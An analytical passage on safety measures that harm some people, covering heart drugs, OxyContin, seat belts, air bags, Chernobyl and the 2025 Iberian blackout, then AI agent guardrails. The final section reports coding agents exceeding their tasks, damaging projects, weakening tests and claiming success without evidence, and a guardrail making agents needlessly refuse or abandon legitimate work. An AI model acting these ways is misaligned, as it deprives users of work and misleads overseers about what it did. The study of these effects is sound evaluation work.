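Doctors were also unlikely to notice the harm in their own practice. A doctor who treated 20 such patients could expect one or two to die within ten months, compared with one or none if the patients took no drug. Sudden death after a heart attack was not surprising, and the patient's last recording would have shown that the drug was working.

The small possible benefit should have prompted more caution. Only 2.2% of patients in the placebo group had an arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, so even a perfect drug could have lowered that risk by only 2.2 percentage points, while a harmful one could have raised it by much more. When fewer patients stand to gain, a harmful route needs to affect fewer people to outweigh the benefit. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the results especially surprising because the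 patients' risk of arrhythmic death was only moderate, but that moderate risk also limited how many patients the drugs could help.

Researchers later looked for the partner condition. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991) compares patients whose heart attack had left a Q wave on their electrocardiogram with patients whose attack had not. When more time had passed since the attack, the drugs raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more in patients without the Q wave. One possible reason is that these patients have more living muscle with a poor blood supply, which the drugs could make unstable. This is a subgroup finding from a single trial, so it only suggests a possible partner condition.

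The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that patients like those in the trial should take neither drug. With Dengvaxia, a blood test could separate the people who would benefit from those at risk, but nobody had such a test for these heart patients, or good evidence that any of them would benefit.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

The vaccine and the heart drugs caused harm through their effects on the body. A measure can also cause harm by leading people to do something more dangerous.

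OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the original pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced that pill with one that is hard to crush or dissolve. The protective measure is the new pill, the alternative is the old one, and the harm is death from overdose. The partner conditions are dependence on opioids, which the new pill doesn't treat, and access to a more dangerous drug, such as heroin.

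Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, but heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The timing alone is weak evidence that the reformulated pill caused the rise, because state and federal authorities were also cracking down on opioids in other ways. There was no obvious comparison group either, since the reformulated pill replaced the original everywhere at once.

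Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, solved this by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states where more people had misused the old one. Their basic model is:

heroin death rate in a state and year = state effect + year effect + δ × the state's OxyContin misuse before 2010 + error

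The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that were equal across the country. A separate δ for each year measures how strongly earlier misuse was related to heroin deaths that year, relative to 2009. The comparison is fair if heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would have followed parallel paths without the new pill.

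Before 2010, δ was close to zero in every year, which supports that assumption. It rose just after the reformulation and kept rising. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in the simplest version of the analysis, and 3.6 more after Alpert and colleagues adjusted for overall painkiller misuse. By the lower estimate, the new pill would have added about two more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

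Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation may account for up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than the difference between states. The year effects remove any change that affected all states equally, so one has to extrapolate from relative differences to a national total.

Total overdose deaths didn't change measurably. Deaths from heroin rose, and deaths from other opioids seem to have fallen by about as much, although the estimates for other opioids are imprecise. The new pill may therefore have caused about as many deaths as it prevented.

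The balance may have worsened later. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, find that over a longer period the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow and change. According to the NBER's summary of their work, *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, overall overdose rates rose in places where people had misused OxyContin. A larger illegal market can also harm people who never took OxyContin, so the comparison has the same problem as in the case of the burglar alarms that sent burglars next door.

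### The objection about generic oxycodone

Zhang and Guth (2021) challenge this account most directly in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, arguing that earlier researchers overlooked the obvious substitute, oxycodone from other manufacturers. A court had recently released records of every sale of pain pills to pharmacies, which showed that OxyContin made up only 18% of oxycodone sales by weight in 2006. Researchers had assumed a much larger share, based on figures from the early 2000s.

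Zhang and Guth repeated the analysis for 379 metropolitan areas, with separate measures of earlier exposure to OxyContin and to other oxycodone. They estimate that in areas with high OxyContin misuse, sales of other oxycodone offset 68% of the fall in OxyContin sales. Exposure to OxyContin no longer predicted heroin deaths, but exposure to other oxycodone did. When they left other oxycodone out of the analysis, they reproduced the earlier result. They conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

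Comparing areas within the same state is an improvement because it removes differences in state policy. But the national drug survey used for the new exposure measure asked about OxyContin by name and had no equivalent question about generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth instead used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, on the grounds that many people call any oxycodone pill a "Perc". They also multiplied each state's misuse rate by local sales, which assumes that people misuse the same proportion of pills everywhere in a state. Areas with high exposure to one kind of pill tend to have high exposure to the other, so an error in either measure could lead the analysis to attribute the effects of one kind to the other.

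It remains uncertain how much of the rise in heroin deaths the new pill caused. Neither analysis shows that the pill reduced total overdose deaths in its first few years, and in both, many people switched to another opioid. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced it with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating addiction might work better than cutting off one drug. In the sufficient-cause model, treating addiction means removing dependence, which is a component cause of the harm whichever drug people use.

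### Seat belts and the Peltzman effect

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers could undo the benefit of car safety rules. A driver who feels safer may drive less carefully, which endangers other people. Economists call this the Peltzman effect or, more generally, risk compensation. Gerald Wilde later went further and proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their driving to reach it.

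The size of drivers' response matters. Suppose nobody wears a seat belt and 40,000 people die on the roads each year, 35,000 of them in cars and 5,000 outside them. Belts then cut the risk of death for people in cars by 45%, in the middle of the range from laboratory evidence. If driving doesn't change, deaths fall to 24,250.

| Increase in danger from careless driving | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars | Total |
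|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,250 | 5,000 | 24,250 |
| 10% | 21,175 | 5,500 | 26,675 |
| 65% | 31,763 | 8,250 | 40,013 |

Driving would have to become about 65% more dangerous to cancel the whole benefit of seat belts. If it became 10% more dangerous, belts would still save more than 13,000 lives a year, but 500 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would die. The claim that belts increase deaths would then be false for the population as a whole but true for these road users, who are not the people wearing the belts.

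One way to test this is to look at pedestrians, whom seat belts can affect only by changing how people drive. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all American states from 1983 to 1997. Most states passed seat belt laws during this period, but in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states with and without a new law.

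Cohen and Einav also had to deal with confounding by indication, because people are more likely to fasten their seat belts when driving is dangerous. They think this is probably why some earlier researchers found that belts increased deaths. To avoid the problem, Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of belts using only the changes in use predicted from seat belt laws. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11.

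With this correction, belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. If more careless driving explained part of the gap, deaths outside cars should have risen too.

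Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the results, extended the data to 2019, and used newer statistical methods that let a law's effect vary by state and year. The stronger laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and the main models again showed no effect on people outside cars. Some alternative models did show an effect. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to more populous states, upgrading from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

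The evidence against full offsetting is much stronger than the evidence against any offsetting. Full offsetting would have left deaths in cars unchanged, but they fell. A small increase in danger to pedestrians is harder to rule out, because far fewer people die outside cars and year-to-year variation could hide a modest change.

Seat belts may differ from the new OxyContin pill in what they took away. The pill blocked an effect that dependent users badly wanted and could get from other opioids. A seat belt lets drivers drive as they did before, and many may have no particular wish to drive faster.

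## Worked cases from engineering

Careless driving seems to undo little of the benefit of seat belts. Passenger air bags caused harm more directly, by hitting people. American regulators required early air bags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an adult man in a 30-mph crash, so manufacturers made bags that inflated hard enough to stop a heavy body, and these bags hit children in the same seat with the same force.

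### Passenger air bags in the 1990s

The sufficient cause therefore includes full-force inflation as well as the air bag, a hard crash and a small body close to the dashboard. Hard braking before the crash often threw an unbelted child forward into the bag's path, even if he had been sitting well back. A rear-facing infant seat in the front held a baby's head a few inches from the dashboard, even when the parents had fastened everything correctly.

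The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributed about 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal air bags. Most of the dead were children. The agency also estimates that frontal air bags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. The periods differ, but frontal air bags clearly did not increase deaths across the population.

The number of lives saved is estimated from death rates, and most of the people saved were drivers. The number of deaths caused by airbags comes from investigations of individual crashes, mainly at low speed, in which the victim would almost certainly have survived without the airbag. These investigations can sometimes identify people of the harmed type, which death counts alone can't do. They probably miss children killed by the airbag in severe crashes, because nobody can be sure that those children would otherwise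 have survived.

In 1997, Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had air bags for both front seats with cars that had one only for the driver. In frontal crashes, front-seat passengers died about 18% less often in cars with a passenger air bag, but children under ten in that seat died about 34% more often. The figure for children is based on far fewer deaths.

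On those figures, passenger bags would increase total deaths only if children made up more than about 35% (18/52) of the passengers who would die without the bags. The true threshold is slightly higher because the 18% already includes the children. The threshold is a share of deaths, not of passengers, because both percentages compare actual deaths with expected deaths.

Engineers could remove one component of the cause by weakening the air bags, and parents could remove another by moving children to the back seat. In 1997, NHTSA changed its test so that manufacturers could fit weaker bags, and later rules required bags that adjust to a small passenger or switch off. Nearly nine in ten of the deaths NHTSA attributed to air bags happened in vehicles from before the 1998 model year. This share overstates the effect of the weaker bags, because the older cars had been on the road longer and parents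 were also moving children to the back.

A weaker air bag might fail to stop a large unbelted adult, but later comparisons of death rates found no clear sign of this. Braver and colleagues estimated that sitting in the back reduced children's risk of death by about a third in cars with no air bags and by nearly half in cars with a passenger air bag.

### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nine seconds later, instruments signalled that fuel channels were bursting. The button sent neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction, but in an RBMK-1000 reactor like this one, the rods could briefly accelerate the reaction.

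The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It revises their 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet officials who blamed the operators, and includes the findings of a Soviet state commission.

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. In an RBMK, water absorbs more neutrons than steam or graphite does, so replacing water with either one adds reactivity.

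Each control rod had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. The displacer gave the operator stronger control in normal operation. When the operator raised the rod, graphite instead of water filled the space the absorber had left, so moving the rod had a greater effect on the reactor.

But each rod's graphite displacer was shorter than the seven-metre core. When a rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel and added reactivity there, while the absorber was only beginning to enter at the top. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

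A rod that was already partly lowered didn't have this problem to the same degree. The effect of the button therefore depended on how many rods started near the top. Operators had a rough measure of this, the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorption still available in the core as a number of standard rods. The Soviet commission cites calculations made after the accident:

| Margin when the rods start to move | Effect on reactivity |
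|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Falls strongly |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Falls only weakly in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 rods | Rises for the first 8 seconds |

The button's effect reversed depending on how much absorption was in the core, which is a crossover interaction. Engineers who tested the button with 30 rods' worth of absorption would have found that it worked. Just before the accident, the core had about 8 rods' worth, but engineers calculated that figure only afterwards, from a magnetic tape.

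The reactor reached that state in several steps:

1. The staff wanted to test whether a turbine could keep cooling pumps running while it slowed down after losing its steam. They began lowering the reactor's power on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power for hours.
2. Soon after midnight, during a change of control systems, thermal power fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up. Operators pulled out more rods to compensate, but reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.
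3. The xenon was thickest in the middle of the core. The reactions above and below it had become almost independent, so the bottom could run out of control by itself. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, and a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam.
4. At 01:23:04 the test began, and four of the eight pumps started to slow down.
5. At 01:23:40 the operator pressed the button. In many channels at once, graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core.
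6. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Calculations suggest that nearly all the power moved to the lower part of the core and that total power rose several tens of times in about five seconds. The heat turned water to steam, which added more reactivity.
7. Fuel broke up and burst its channels. The pressure shifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down.

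The harmful sufficient cause therefore contains the shutdown signal, rods that start at the top with water beneath their graphite, a nearly separate reaction at the bottom, and water close to boiling. It also contains the reactor's tendency to gain power as steam forms, which pulling out the rods strengthened. Pulling out the rods made an emergency more likely and also made the emergency shutdown more dangerous, so the shutdown button's average effect over all reactor states would have been a poor guide to its effect in an emergency.

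The operators had little chance of seeing this. According to the IAEA, they thought the margin was for keeping power evenly spread across the core. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

The designers knew about the rods' effect. Engineers had observed it in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also at Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but didn't make them. Apparently, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

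He proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Even this limit might not have been enough. The Soviet commission pointed out that it could have left a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, below the existing minimum of 15.

### The dispute about the button

Nobody knows for certain whether the button started the surge in power or added to one that had already begun. The Soviet commission concluded that pressing it initiated the accident. It found that neither power nor pressure had required intervention during the 36-second test, and it couldn't establish why the operator pressed the button. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one involving the rods' graphite was consistent with it.

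Those data have large gaps because the main recording program didn't store power or reactivity and tracked only nine of the 211 rods. In a rival view described in Nuclear Engineering International, the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off boiling at the bottom of the core, and the steam then spread quickly upwards. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant, disputed the advisers' account in a reply in the same publication. He argued that regulations allowed the reactor to run with its water at or near boiling, so a reactor that exploded in that state was at fault. He had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the design, though the commission also rejected the idea that the pumps had failed.

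The advisers took a middle position. They thought steam from the falling water flow had probably added some reactivity and the rods were probably a decisive contributory factor. They also thought nobody might ever know for certain.

If the surge had already begun and would have destroyed the reactor anyway, the reactor was of the doomed type at 01:23:40. If pressing the button started the surge, the reactor was of the harmed type, at least over the next few seconds. Over a longer period, its type depends on what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button then, because somebody had to shut the reactor down eventually. The commission suspected that from about half past midnight no use of this shutdown system would have been safe, even for a routine shutdown after the test.

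One of the advisers' corrections supports that suspicion. The operators had blocked an automatic signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. In 1986, the advisers wrote that this signal would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 they thought it might well have destroyed the reactor at the start of the test instead of 36 seconds later.

The advisers thought the dispute hardly mattered to engineers deciding what to repair, because the fault existed and could have caused the accident. That seems right, since a fault that could cause an accident is worth fixing even if something else caused the one that night.

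The RBMK repairs also show that there were many ways to keep the emergency shutdown while removing the other conditions that made it dangerous. Operators reset the rods so that they always started 1.2 metres inside the core, and later fitted rods that left no column of water below the graphite. They also added fixed absorbers, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, and installed a separate set of 24 fast rods that act in less than 2.5 seconds.

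### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

One activation of a safety device was enough to cause harm at Chernobyl, while in the blackout in Spain and Portugal many separate devices operated one after another. Both countries lost all their mainland demand, which was 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 megawatts in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

The protective measure in this case is the overvoltage relay, a switch that disconnects a generator when the voltage on its connection gets so high that it could damage the equipment. The realistic alternative is a relay that waits longer or trips at a higher voltage, since few owners would run a generator with no relay at all. The harm is a blackout, which the owner of a single generator does not have in mind when choosing the setting.

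Disconnecting a generator can raise the voltage for its neighbours in two ways. Both involve reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing any work. A surplus of it raises the voltage. Many generators absorb some reactive power, but they stop doing so when they are disconnected. Power lines also produce a surplus when they carry little current, so if generators in the south-west stop sending electricity across the country, some lines carry less current and the voltage rises further.

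ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The last five rows of the table come from ENTSO-E's slides summarising the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the first row comes from an Enlit World article on the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | 208 MW of small wind and solar generators disconnect, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
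| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three large losses add up to 2,010 megawatts, or about 8% of Spanish demand, and happened within 20 seconds. Spain and Portugal also had automatic schemes for disconnecting customers in an emergency. The schemes operated but couldn't stop the collapse, because disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, and the problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it may have pushed the voltage up further.

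Two earlier precautions had reduced the safety margin. When power began to oscillate across the grid that day, the Spanish and French operators took agreed steps that calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators also switched off shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. These had to be switched back on by hand. By 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

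### How much ENTSO-E attributes to the disconnections

ENTSO-E gives no percentage. The panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. Its diagram of causes puts the overvoltage disconnections in the middle of the sequence, where they lead to a loss of absorption, which leads to a fast rise in voltage. Several other conditions made this possible:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, which left little room before relays disconnected generators. Portugal's limit was 420.
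- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't respond when the voltage changed.
- Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.
- Many relays had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid.

No percentage is given because, when several components are all necessary to one sufficient cause, each accounts for the whole result. Removing any one of them would have prevented it. Power Magazine reports simulations in which larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and different relay settings might have prevented it too. The limited reserves and the relay settings could therefore each be responsible for 100% of the blackout, and dividing the blame between them would not help an engineer work out which is cheaper to fix.

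Other accounts emphasize different factors. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, names the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), stressed that the combined events far exceeded the usual standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. Red Eléctrica was responsible for controlling the voltage, so it had an interest in this conclusion, though the sequence of events is consistent with it.

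It is also uncertain how many of the early disconnections were responses to high voltage. The loss in Granada began when a generator's transformer disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that in October 2025 investigators still didn't know why two substations had disconnected at 12:33:16. The grid voltage recorded for one of them was 435.4 kilovolts, but the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. The evidence for a chain reaction is therefore stronger for the later disconnections than for the first few.

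North Macedonia had a similar blackout on 18 May 2025, three weeks after Spain's. Its grid had run above its limit of 420 kilovolts. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the high voltage disconnected every transformer between the country's main grid and the 110-kilovolt network below it.

### Escalation

In the Iberian blackout, a device that protected one generator increased the danger to the others. This is escalation, in which activating a protective measure changes the situation so that further or worse harm becomes more likely. An air bag that injures a child does harm without escalation, because it doesn't make another air bag more likely to fire.

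A simple model shows how escalation grows. It is not ENTSO-E's model, and it leaves out most of what matters in a real grid. Suppose that each activation directly triggers k more on average. One activation leads to k others, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is less than 1, the expected total, including the first, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Expected total from one activation |
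|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total rises faster as k approaches 1. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 adds one activation, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. At k = 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the chain can continue until nothing is left to disconnect. Physicists use the same formula for neutrons in a reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Chernobyl, the rods may have raised k above 1 in the lower part of the core, so that each neutron produced more than one successor on average.

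A runaway isn't certain even when k is above 1, because a chain may die out early by chance. If the number of further activations each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, about four chains in ten stop by themselves. A grid could therefore get through several dangerous days without a blackout.

Past records can also mislead if k is usually low. Suppose that 100 disconnections in a year came from 80 separate faults. That is an average of 1.25 disconnections per fault, so k is 0.2, which looks safe. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, notes that before the blackout Spain had persistent problems with high voltage, and overvoltage relays frequently disconnected generators and customers. Those disconnections had not brought down the whole grid, which suggests that k was usually below 1. But they don't show what k would be on a day when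 the voltage was already near the limit and many coils were switched off.

The value of k can change so much because it depends on how far one disconnection raises the voltage and how many other generators have relays set just above the present level. Suppose, with invented figures, that each disconnection adds 0.1 kilovolts. If five generators have settings within the next kilovolt, each disconnection triggers an average of 0.5 more, so k is 0.5. With 20 such generators, k is 2. The same grid could be stable at 420 kilovolts and unstable at 435 because many owners had chosen similar settings.

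Testing one relay at a time wouldn't reveal this. The owner of a generator would see that the relay protects the equipment and causes one disconnection, but at k = 0.9 the expected total across the grid is ten. The owner leaves out the other nine, which is the same mistake as judging burglar alarms one house at a time.

Engineers can lower k without removing the relays. Wind and solar plants that respond to voltage, and coils that switch on automatically, would reduce the effect of each disconnection. Relays with higher or more varied settings, or a short delay, would leave fewer generators close to disconnecting, although some equipment would then have to withstand high voltage for longer. Halving k from 0.9 to 0.45 would cut the expected total number of disconnections from 10 to fewer than 2. ENTSO-E's recommendations cover both voltage control and relay settings.

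## Measuring what a guardrail does to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a payment system, over many steps and with limited supervision. A guardrail is a rule, check or filter meant to keep the agent from unsafe actions. To measure a guardrail's effect, researchers can save the starting state of a task, let the agent attempt it without the guardrail, then restore the saved state and let the agent attempt it again with the guardrail. This is close to rerunning the same event with one safety measure changed. Nobody can do that for the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025 to see whether different relay settings would have kept the power on.

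Running the same tasks with and without the guardrail avoids several of the difficulties in judging Dengvaxia or OxyContin. The guardrail can't be used mainly on the dangerous tasks, and if every run starts from a fresh copy, one run can't change the risk in another. Chance still affects the results, because an agent that attempts the same task twice, with nothing changed, may finish it safely the first time and delete the wrong files the second.

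### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave agents 500 programming tasks and repeated them ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and settings. Depending on the combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst repeats. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick the most probable next word, didn't remove the variation, partly because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different plans. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists two more sources of randomness, the outside services that agents call and the way researchers score the results.

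A task therefore has two probabilities of misbehavior, one with the guardrail and one without it, rather than two fixed outcomes. Statisticians call these stochastic potential outcomes, an idea that *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) traces to work by Sander Greenland in 1987. Rerunning the task with and without the guardrail gives an estimate of each probability. If an agent misbehaves in 30 of 100 runs without the guardrail and in 20 of 100 with it, the guardrail lowers the risk on that task from about 30% to about 20%.

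Researchers usually can't test whether a protective measure raises the probability of harm for a particular person, but they can test a version of this claim for AI agents. By rerunning an agent on the same task enough times with and without a guardrail, they can find out whether the guardrail raises the probability of harm on that task, even if it lowers the average across tasks. They still can't find out whether a particular run that went wrong would have gone right without the guardrail.

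### Why replaying the random numbers doesn't help

It may seem possible to determine what an agent would have done without its guardrail, since the randomness in a model's choice of words comes from random numbers that a computer can store. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to reuse those numbers to generate what a model would have written under different conditions. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to infer suitable numbers from text a model already wrote.

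The answer depends on how the software turns numbers into words. Suppose a task comes down to one choice between a safe and an unsafe command. The probability of the unsafe command is 30% without the guardrail and 20% with it, and the software chooses by drawing a random number between 0 and 1.

| When the agent gives the unsafe command | Runs harmed | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Number below 0.3 without the guardrail, below 0.2 with it | 0% | 10% |
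| Number below 0.3 without the guardrail, above 0.8 with it | 20% | 30% |
| A separate number for each condition | 14% | 24% |

All three versions give 30% and 20% in reruns, so no number of reruns could tell them apart. The share of runs harmed would depend on a programming detail that has nothing to do with safety. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the usual method is also biased, because it always raises the probability of the word the model originally wrote. A guardrail that adds instructions may also change how many words the agent writes before it acts, and after that the stored numbers no longer correspond to the same choices.

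The two probabilities are enough for most decisions about guardrails. But they are a poor basis for blaming the guardrail for one bad run, just as death counts couldn't settle the family's lawsuit over the air bag.

### AgentGuard's 600 runs

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on Claude Code, a programming agent, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Dai and Wang condensed 461 records of coding agents misbehaving into 15 rules, such as not weakening a failing test unless the task is to correct that test. AgentGuard gives the agent the rules that apply to its current instruction, but it can't block an action.

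Dai and Wang then tried the rules on 100 other tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. Each task mixed legitimate work with one step meant to provoke misbehaviour, such as an unsafe request or a command that didn't exist, so the failure rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. Three reviewers read all 600 runs and called a run abnormal if, for instance, the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project or claimed success without evidence.

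| Share of runs | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Provoking step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
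| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

The population claim is false for these tasks, because abnormal behaviour fell by more than half. We need the results for each task to see whether AgentGuard made any of them more dangerous.

| Abnormal behaviour appeared | Tasks | Response type it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Only without AgentGuard | 41 | Saved |
| In both conditions | 33 | Doomed |
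| Only with AgentGuard | 3 | Harmed |
| In neither condition | 23 | Immune |

Abnormal behaviour appeared in 74 tasks without AgentGuard and 36 with it. By the formula used earlier for people, the share of tasks harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 26% based on those totals alone. The paired results would narrow that range to 3% if each task had fixed outcomes, but outcomes vary between runs, and each row compares one set of three runs with another.

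Dai and Wang don't explain how they classified a task whose three runs disagreed, which also affects what the rows mean. They can't have required all three runs to be abnormal, because 74 tasks would then have produced 222 abnormal runs, and there were only 207. They may have required only one abnormal run, or two.

Suppose the agent attempted each task three times with AgentGuard and three times without it, and one instance of misbehaviour was enough to count. A task with a 20% chance of misbehaviour per attempt in both conditions would have a 25% chance of appearing in the "only with AgentGuard" row, even though the guardrail made no difference to it. Twelve such tasks would produce three false cases of harm on average. The count can also miss real harm. If AgentGuard raised the chance of misbehaviour on a task from one in three to a certainty, that task would have a 70% chance of appearing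 in the "both" row. The true number of tasks that AgentGuard made more dangerous could therefore be lower or higher than three.

Under the same assumption, the paired results do narrow the limits on the share of runs harmed. The overall rates allow a share of up to 26.7%. But Kallus's method of calculating limits group by group also works when each task is its own group:

- In 64 tasks, no run with AgentGuard was abnormal, so these tasks add nothing to the upper limit.
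- In the 33 tasks in the "both" row, a harmed run is possible only to the extent that the agent sometimes behaved normally without AgentGuard. It did so in at most 15 runs, because the 74 tasks had 222 unguarded runs and 207 were abnormal.
- The 3 tasks in the "only with AgentGuard" row had nine guarded runs, and all nine might count.

That makes at most 24 runs in 300, or 8%. The figure is based on frequencies from three runs, which may differ from the true probabilities, so the real limit could be higher.

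More runs would help. With three runs per condition, the most one-sided result possible for a task is three abnormal runs with the guardrail and none without. If three of the six runs are abnormal and the guardrail has no effect, this split happens 1 time in 20, so it is weak evidence when there are 100 tasks to look through. About 60 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the rate of abnormal runs on a single task. At Dai and Wang's average of 16 cents per run, those 120 runs would cost roughly $20, plus the much larger cost of having people read the results.

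### What the reviewers attributed to AgentGuard

The reviewers also judged whether AgentGuard had made a difference in each of the 300 guarded runs, much as crash investigators judged whether an air bag had killed a child. They found it had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs and caused it in 7. It had also prevented some legitimate work in 55 runs, including one of those 7.

Those judgements imply a net fall of 122 abnormal runs, close to the fall of 127 recorded in the experiment. This is reassuring, but the comparison only tests the net fall, not the two numbers subtracted to get it.

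The reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrail because its instructions appeared in the records. A reviewer who expected AgentGuard to work might have judged ambiguous actions more leniently in guarded runs. The three reviewers agreed closely before they discussed their differences, but reviewers who shared that expectation would also agree. All the runs used one small model and one code project, so the study would have missed any partner condition absent from both.

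The clearest harm is to legitimate work, which the agent needlessly refused or abandoned in 58 runs (19.3%) with AgentGuard. Dai and Wang report no such runs without it. When a harm never happens without a measure, the upper and lower limits on the share harmed by the measure are the same. So if the stated harm is abandoned work, AgentGuard harmed 19.3% of runs, and the totals are, unusually, enough to settle the claim about individual runs. This result depends on the count without AgentGuard really being zero. Dai and Wang give it as zero in their text but leave the entry blank in their results table, and the unguarded agent failed to complete all the legitimate work in half of its runs.

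AgentGuard's adverse effects, including abandoned work, were most common under the rules for writing reports and for interpreting projects and file paths. Those rules are the obvious places to look for a partner condition.

### Correct runs that a guardrail spoils

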